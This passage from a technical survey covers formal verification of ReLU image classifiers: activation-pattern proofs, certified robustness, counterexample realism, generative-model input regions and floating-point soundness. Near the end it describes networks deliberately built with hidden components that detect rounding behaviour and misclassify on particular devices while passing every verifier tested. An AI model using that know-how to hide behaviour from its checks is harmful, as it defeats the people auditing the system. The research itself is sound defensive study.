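The proof is useful because it covers the whole set of inputs, most of which nobody will ever run. It adds little for an individual image, because the user has to run the network to check whether the image follows the pattern for digit 1, and that run also produces the network's answer.

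The proof also does not establish that the answer is correct. At δ = 0.99, 24 test images followed the pattern of a digit other than their label. If a verifier has proved the pattern, the network will always assign such an image a digit that differs from its label. Geng and colleagues show several such images that look mislabelled to a human, so some of the errors may be in the labels.

### Removing neurons from the pattern

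An activation pattern that lists fewer neurons covers more inputs but is harder to verify. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for neurons that can be left out of a pattern. Its basic method starts with a pattern that Marabou can verify and tries removing each neuron in turn. If Marabou can still prove the property, the neuron stays out; otherwise the method puts it back.

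The resulting pattern is minimal, meaning that removing any further neuron would break the proof, provided Marabou decides every query within five minutes. If Marabou doesn't decide in time, the neuron goes back on the list even though the proof may not need it. A minimal pattern isn't necessarily the shortest one that works, because trying the neurons in a different order can give a different list.

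Calling the verifier once for each neuron takes a lot of computation, so they also tested two shortcuts. The first removes neurons in random groups. The second attacks the network to find misclassified images and keeps the neurons whose states on those images differ from the pattern. The table gives the results for digit 0 on the four-layer MNIST network.

| Method | Neurons listed | Verifier calls | Test images covered (%) |
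|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5 |
| Remove one neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8 |
| Remove random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0 |
| Use attacks | 618 | 15 | 81.3 |

The shortest pattern covers about as many test images as the δ = 1.0 pattern did in the earlier paper, but Marabou can verify it. Digits 1 and 4 gave similar results. The results for the other digits are less trustworthy, because the appendix repeats the same pattern sizes and coverage for several of them. The original pattern's coverage is also lower than the 79 per cent in the earlier paper, although the network and δ appear to be the same.

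In a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, removing neurons one at a time from the pattern for one class reduced it from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of test data from 81.4 to 95.4 per cent.

Geng, Wang and colleagues estimate that the shorter pattern for digit 0 covers a region 10^8 times larger. To get this figure, they start from a central training image and stretch a box along each pixel dimension until it leaves the region. With 784 pixels, a small increase in width can produce this ratio, since a box only 2.4 per cent wider in each direction has 10^8 times the volume.

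### Coverage of an ACAS Xu advisory

When a network has few inputs, researchers can measure how much of a class an activation pattern covers. Geng, Wang and colleagues did this for the region where one ACAS Xu network advises a weak left turn during a head-on encounter. Verified balls around three reference points covered 4.23 per cent of this region. The three points' individual patterns covered 7.64 per cent, and a single pattern shared by all three covered 10.61 per cent.

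A pattern built from data across the whole area covered only 26.36 per cent of it, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43 per cent. In the published version, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an increase from 21.37 to 54.43 per cent for the same advisory and type of encounter, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In both versions, a large part of the area remained outside the pattern.

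### From a pattern to a proof about a ball

A verified pattern could still help to verify an ordinary ball. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a two-step proof that every input in a region has the desired output. The first step shows that every input in the region follows a pattern, and the second shows that every input that follows the pattern has the desired output. The second step can be reused for other regions whose inputs all follow the pattern.

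If the region is a ball, the first step means proving that every listed neuron is stable there and in the required state. Geng and colleagues skip this step by restricting the ball to inputs that follow the pattern. A shorter pattern would make the step easier because, for digit 0, only 480 neurons would need to be proved stable instead of 751. Listed neurons in the first layer can be checked directly with the switching-radius formula. But if the ball contains a misclassified image, the first step must fail for any verified pattern, however short.

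Prophecy, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues, learns patterns from a single layer with a decision tree. It then uses Marabou to prove them within limits taken from the training data, so its proofs also cover only part of the input space. On a convolutional MNIST network, it took 15 seconds to prove a rule for digit 5 that covered 78 per cent of the test images of that digit. This rule sets limits on the ten neurons of the final layer, which makes it much easier to prove than a rule about earlier layers. A rule for digit 2, based on on–off states in the layer before, covered only 18 per cent of that digit's test images. For this rule, Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three.

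### Patterns without proofs

For larger networks, researchers use patterns without verifying them. Geng, Wang and colleagues built patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier too large to verify with Marabou. The fully connected layers they examined have 8,192 neurons. To test whether the patterns could detect attacks, they made 100 misclassified copies of each selected image. Every copy broke the pattern of the image's original class.

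This does not make the patterns a reliable filter. In use, an input's original class is unknown, so the filter would have to check the pattern for the class the network predicts. An altered 1 that the network classifies as an 8 might follow the pattern for 8 and pass the check. This could happen even if no input follows the patterns for both 1 and 8.

Some of the 2025 work uses activation patterns to explain or predict a network's behaviour. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) models the images of each class as a Gaussian distribution, estimates the most likely patterns, and checks how many test images produce one of them. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives each neuron a threshold that separates one class from the others, then combines the neurons into logical rules. On four small benchmarks, the rules agreed with the network on 90 to 93 per cent of inputs. The method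 also works on a transformer that recognises emotions in tweets, but it approximates the network's decisions without proving anything about them.

Gopinath and colleagues used Prophecy to predict when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, would correctly classify a picture of a car or truck. They had 263,168 activation values per image but fewer than 500 images to learn from. One rule for predicting correct classifications was right every time on the training images but only 67 per cent of the time on new ones.

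## Whether verified regions contain the inputs a network meets

Researchers usually choose an input region that is easy to describe, such as a ball or a box, but the inputs the network receives in use may be quite different from those in the region.

A "verified" result is true but incomplete if the region leaves out inputs that occur in use. In Geng and colleagues' comparison of MNIST images, for example, a ball of radius 0.05 around one image contained no other image of the same digit. A "falsified" result still reveals a real failure if the counterexample could occur in use.

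If the region includes inputs that never occur, a "verified" result is stronger than necessary, but a "falsified" result is ambiguous because the counterexample may be an image that no camera would produce. Serra and colleagues' limit on total brightness removes some of these images from the pixel box. Inputs that never occur can also make neurons unstable, so the verifier may have to split neurons that stay active or stay inactive on every input that does occur.

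Some inputs may have no clear right answer. A ball around a handwritten 7 may contain an image that looks as much like a 1 as a 7, yet the property requires the network to classify it as a 7.

### Certified answers on traffic signs

Most robustness experiments use labelled images and exclude those the network misclassifies. New images have no labels when the network is in use, so a verifier can only check whether the predicted class stays the same around each one. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this check separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

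The experiments used four small networks trained on ten classes of German traffic signs, and GPUPoly, a verifier that relaxes the ReLUs and does not branch. An image counts as certified if GPUPoly proves that the predicted class is the same throughout the ball around the image, whether or not that class is correct. For a convolutional network with ordinary training, at a radius of about 0.003, roughly 75 per cent of all test images were certified and correctly classified, and about 1 per cent were certified but misclassified.

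In their rounded example, a small radius reduces the share of correct answers from 90 to 80 per cent and the share of wrong answers from 8 to 2 per cent. If a user accepted only certified answers, about 2 per cent of them would be wrong, compared with about 8 per cent without the check. This is probably because misclassified images tend to lie close to a class boundary. Such images also tend to get low confidence scores, which take only a single run of the network to obtain, but these experiments did not test whether the scores would work as well as certification.

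Franco and colleagues then altered the test images and centred new balls on the altered copies. The table shows the results for two convolutional networks. "Separation" is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 50 per cent the radius is no better than guessing at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

| Test images | Ordinary training: accuracy (%) | Separation (%) | PGD training: accuracy (%) | Separation (%) |
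|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 87.7 |
| Blurred | 91.7 | 79.7 | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 63.8 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 77.2 |
| Shrunk | 38.6 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 54.4 |

On the shrunken signs, where more than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong, a certificate gave almost no information about which to trust. Franco and colleagues conclude that accuracy and certified robustness fall together. This holds only roughly, since blurring reduced accuracy by one point but separation by six in the network with ordinary training.

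### Why distant inputs are easy to certify

Franco and colleagues also prove that a ReLU classifier can be certified robust at inputs sufficiently far from its training data. For almost any input x, the scaled input αx stays within one linear region once α is large enough. In that region, the difference between two class scores is a fixed multiple of α plus a constant, so the leading class's margin grows with α. The theorem assumes that the ball of perturbations around the input fits inside the region and that no two classes have identical weights there.

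For example, suppose the lead of class A over class B is

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 0.2.

At the point (0.6, 0.2) the lead is 0.2, and the robustness radius is 0.1, because lowering x₁ by 0.1 and raising x₂ by 0.1 brings the lead to zero. At (60, 20), a hundred times further from the origin, the lead is 39.8 and the radius is 19.9. Both neurons are stable over this larger ball, so a verifier can prove the property without splitting.

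None of this shows that class A is the right answer at (60, 20). The lead is large because the network extrapolates linearly into a region where it had no training data. The robustness property only compares the network's answer at one input with its answers nearby, so if the answer at the centre is wrong, the proof shows that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. The centre may not even have a right answer. For example, a traffic-sign classifier must assign a photograph of a cat to some class of sign, and a verifier may well prove that it assigns the same class to every image in the ball around that photograph.

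Pixel values can't grow without limit, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the distances in their theorem are unlikely in practice. They therefore also tested whether the certified radius could distinguish real images of unfamiliar things from images of familiar ones. They compared it with four standard detectors, which compute a score from the network's outputs or internal values. The table gives the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one. The last row comes from the supplement to *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024).

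| Network trained on | Training method | Unfamiliar images | Certified radius (%) | Best standard detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | Japanese characters | 87.1 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | Random noise | Japanese characters | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | Clothing | 78.3 | 91.9 |
| Traffic signs | PGD | House numbers | 70.3 | 89.0 |
| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure | House numbers | 34.2 | 97.7 |
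| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure | CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.1 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | House numbers | 65.8 | 89.8 |

The certified radius usually did worse than the best detector, and it took far longer to compute. For 1,000 images on the largest network, GPUPoly needed about 20 minutes for each value of ε.

Outlier exposure trains a network to give no class a high score on a collection of unrelated images. On the network trained this way, unfamiliar images tended to have larger certified radii than traffic signs. At the radius where 95 per cent of the signs were certified, 99.2 per cent of the CIFAR-100 photographs were also certified.

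This result only loosely supports the theorem that Franco and colleagues say it confirms. The theorem concerns inputs at unlimited distances, while these photographs have ordinary pixel values, and in the other traffic-sign networks the radii were still larger on average for signs than for the photographs. The result does show that a certificate can be easier to obtain for a meaningless input than for a real one. Franco and colleagues recommend using a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs alongside the verifier.

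### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

In some counterexamples, the network's new answer is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call a counterexample a false positive if the network's answer is among the labels a domain expert would allow for the altered image. They show an MNIST image of a 0 that α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image resembles a 6, so a person might accept either answer.

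An expert could not inspect thousands of images, so a group of other classifiers determined which labels were acceptable. For MNIST, a label was acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers chose it, and for CIFAR-10, if at least four of 13 did. When no label had enough votes, the threshold was lowered.

The reported false-positive rates of 6.9 per cent for MNIST and 1.95 per cent for CIFAR-10 match only the first network and radius in each set of results. Pooled over all the networks and radii, the rates are 5.7 per cent for MNIST (190 of 3,320 counterexamples) and 3.4 per cent for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231).

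Afzal and colleagues then checked one network from each dataset by eye. For MNIST, the classifiers had flagged 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives. The researchers agreed with 35 and found 44 more that the classifiers had missed, for a total of 79, or 11.4 per cent. (The paper gives 12.86 per cent, which does not match its counts.) The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 was 5.7 per cent. The classifiers found fewer than half of the MNIST false positives that the researchers identified, perhaps because they were trained on the same kind of data as the network under test and tend to make the same mistakes.

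By this measure, nearly nine in ten of the MNIST counterexamples were still real errors, so ambiguous images can't explain most of the "falsified" results at these radii (0.03 for the networks checked by eye).

They also changed the property so that the network could give any label that the group of classifiers had assigned to the original image. If the group had assigned both 1 and 7, only an input that the network labelled as some other digit counted as a counterexample. On the MNIST network they had checked by eye, this change moved 13 of 993 images from falsified to verified. The share of false positives among the remaining counterexamples fell to 3.2 per cent.

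The new property is also weaker. If 1 and 7 are both acceptable labels for the original image, the network can label any image in the ball a 7 without violating the property, even an image that is plainly a 1. Verification therefore raises fewer false alarms but may miss some real errors.

### Searching only images that a model can generate

A different approach replaces the ball of pixel changes with images from a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, called latent variables, into an image. Attaching this model to the front of the classifier forms a single network whose inputs are the latent variables. A verifier can then use an ordinary box of latent values as its region, and every input that reaches the classifier is an image the model can produce.

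*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) built regions this way for a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The generative model was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into latent variables and reconstruct them. There were only two latent variables, each ranging from −3 to 3. One of the paper's 20 properties required the network to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it classifies an image as a sneaker.

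Without the model, the counterexamples looked like random noise or blocks of similar pixels, but with it, many looked like boots, trousers or sandals. Toledo and colleagues measured realism by how closely a second, larger autoencoder could reproduce each counterexample. With the model, the median similarity rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6. This measure probably favours their method, since both autoencoders learned from the same clothing images, but the difference is also easy to see in the pictures.

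Using the model, the verifier nnenum proved 25 problems that it could not prove otherwise. Each of the 20 properties was run five times, so these 25 problems may represent only five different properties. The model has only two latent variables, so the proofs cover only a curved surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Almost any real photograph of a shoe has some detail that puts it off that surface.

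More latent variables can represent more images, but a box of fixed width covers a smaller share of those images. If the variables are independent and standard normal, a box from −3 to 3 in each variable covers 99.5 per cent of the distribution with two variables, but only about 25 per cent with 512.

Toledo and colleagues used generative models with 512 latent variables for DroNet, a drone controller with more than 475,000 neurons. The verifiers could not handle networks of this size, so the researchers searched for counterexamples with PGD alone. PGD found violations in all 50 runs without a generative model, in 28 with an autoencoder and in nine with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The properties may still fail for realistic images in the runs without violations, because a narrow model may have left out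 realistic counterexamples or PGD may have failed to find them.

### Learned distortions of a single image

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative model to define the region to verify. The model takes an image and latent variables that control one kind of change, such as rotation or fog. The region contains every version of the image that the model produces when the latent variables are within δ standard deviations of their mean.

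The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified test images they could certify within 20 minutes each.

| Images | Type of change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare because δ doesn't correspond to a fixed number of degrees or pixels. The model scales it separately for each image, and each type of change has its own model. The counts are also lower bounds on the number of robust images, since the verifier may have timed out on some.

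In another experiment, Wu and colleagues compared four training methods on sheared digits. Two of the networks had almost the same accuracy on images from the generative model, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier could certify only 37.0 per cent of the images for one and 73.8 per cent for the other. Accuracy on sampled images was a poor guide to what the verifier could prove, even though the samples and the regions came from the same model. The verifier certified the most images, 86.6 per cent, for a network trained to handle this type of change.

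A proof over generated images applies to real images only to the extent that the generative model reproduces them. Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, if training goes well, a real altered image is likely to lie close to some generated image. To cover a real image that is close to a generated one but not identical to it, the verifier would also have to prove that the class stays the same in a small ball around each generated image. When verification fails, a person can inspect the counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generative model is at fault, but a successful proof does not reveal which images the generative model cannot produce.

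*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes a benchmark of this kind, in which Marabou's developers joined a model of sheared digits to an MNIST classifier. The verifier must prove that the classifier is correct on every image generated from one digit and a ball of latent values. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA among the tools entered in this benchmark the following year, and Ladner and colleagues report that a newer tool, ACT, attempted it in 2026. The competition awards points only for correct answers, so its scores do not show how many neurons were stable.

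### Neurons in generated regions

A more realistic region can make a neuron stable. Suppose a generative model with one latent variable t, between −0.4 and 0.4, produces the images (0.5 + t, 0.5 − t). One pixel brightens exactly as much as the other darkens, so the earlier neuron z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 always equals 0.5 and is stable. The smallest box that contains these images lets each pixel range independently from 0.1 to 0.9, so z ranges from −0.3 to 1.3 and the neuron is unstable.

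The verifier benefits only if it expresses its bounds in terms of t. Interval arithmetic would compute a separate range for each pixel, which gives the box again. The proof also depends on the input model being right. If a camera sometimes produces the darker image (0.2, 0.2), the neuron is off for that image, and the proof does not cover it.

The generative model adds neurons to the verification problem. In the clothing experiment, Toledo and colleagues' decoder had 24 hidden neurons and used two more ReLUs per pixel to approximate a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. With 784 pixels per image, the decoder added 1,592 ReLUs, any of which may be unstable. Wu and colleagues kept the true sigmoids, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Unlike a stable ReLU, a sigmoid is never exactly linear, so the verifier has to approximate it even over a tiny region.

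Wu and colleagues first bound each sigmoid with two straight lines, then add tighter bounds only where a spurious counterexample shows they are needed. For one pair of MNIST networks, this raised the average certified δ from 0.139 to 0.157, but it also raised the average time from 8 to 84 seconds.

Replacing hundreds of free pixels with a few latent variables sharply lowers Froese and colleagues' limit on the number of linear pieces, but the extra layers and neurons raise it again. Measurements would be needed to tell which effect is larger. Wu and colleagues report certified images and running times, and Toledo and colleagues report counterexamples and proofs. Like Franco and colleagues and Afzal and colleagues, they don't report how many neurons were stable. These experiments therefore can't show whether neurons that never switch between active and inactive on the training data are more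 often stable over realistic regions than over balls.

### The network that runs in practice

Even if a verified region contains every input a network meets, the result may not hold for the network as it runs, because verifiers use a model with exact real arithmetic, while computers round after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which may vary between devices and even between runs on the same device.

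Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5, which equals 0.5. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If the computer adds the terms from left to right, the 1 is lost and the result is −0.5. If it cancels the two large numbers first, the result is 0.5. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that the neuron is active in the mathematical network, even though the neuron may be inactive in the deployed one.

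Computing the proof with more precision does not help, because the proof would still concern the mathematical network. Many verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up so that the exact value always lies between them. But a verifier that cancels the large numbers first gets 0.5 for both bounds, and the deployed value of −0.5 lies outside them. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds valid for exact arithmetic need not be valid for a deployed network. They know of no verifier sound when the order of operations can change unpredictably.

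They built networks with hidden components that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network can behave normally in exact arithmetic but give wrong classes on a particular device. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, which is a serious problem for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier.

These networks were designed to deceive, and an ordinary network is much less sensitive to rounding. If rounding moves a pre-activation from just above zero to just below it, the ReLU's output changes only slightly. This could change the predicted class mainly where two classes are almost tied.

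Such near-ties have still caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting a slightly looser version of it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required each counterexample to lie strictly inside the input region and ran it with a fixed version of the software. A tool still received full points if its counterexample's output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that answer to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. They note that a different implementation could still give a different verdict in these cases.

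Szász and colleagues mention a possible solution, fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places. Its rounding errors have known limits, so a verifier could include them in its bounds and prove the property for the network that actually runs.
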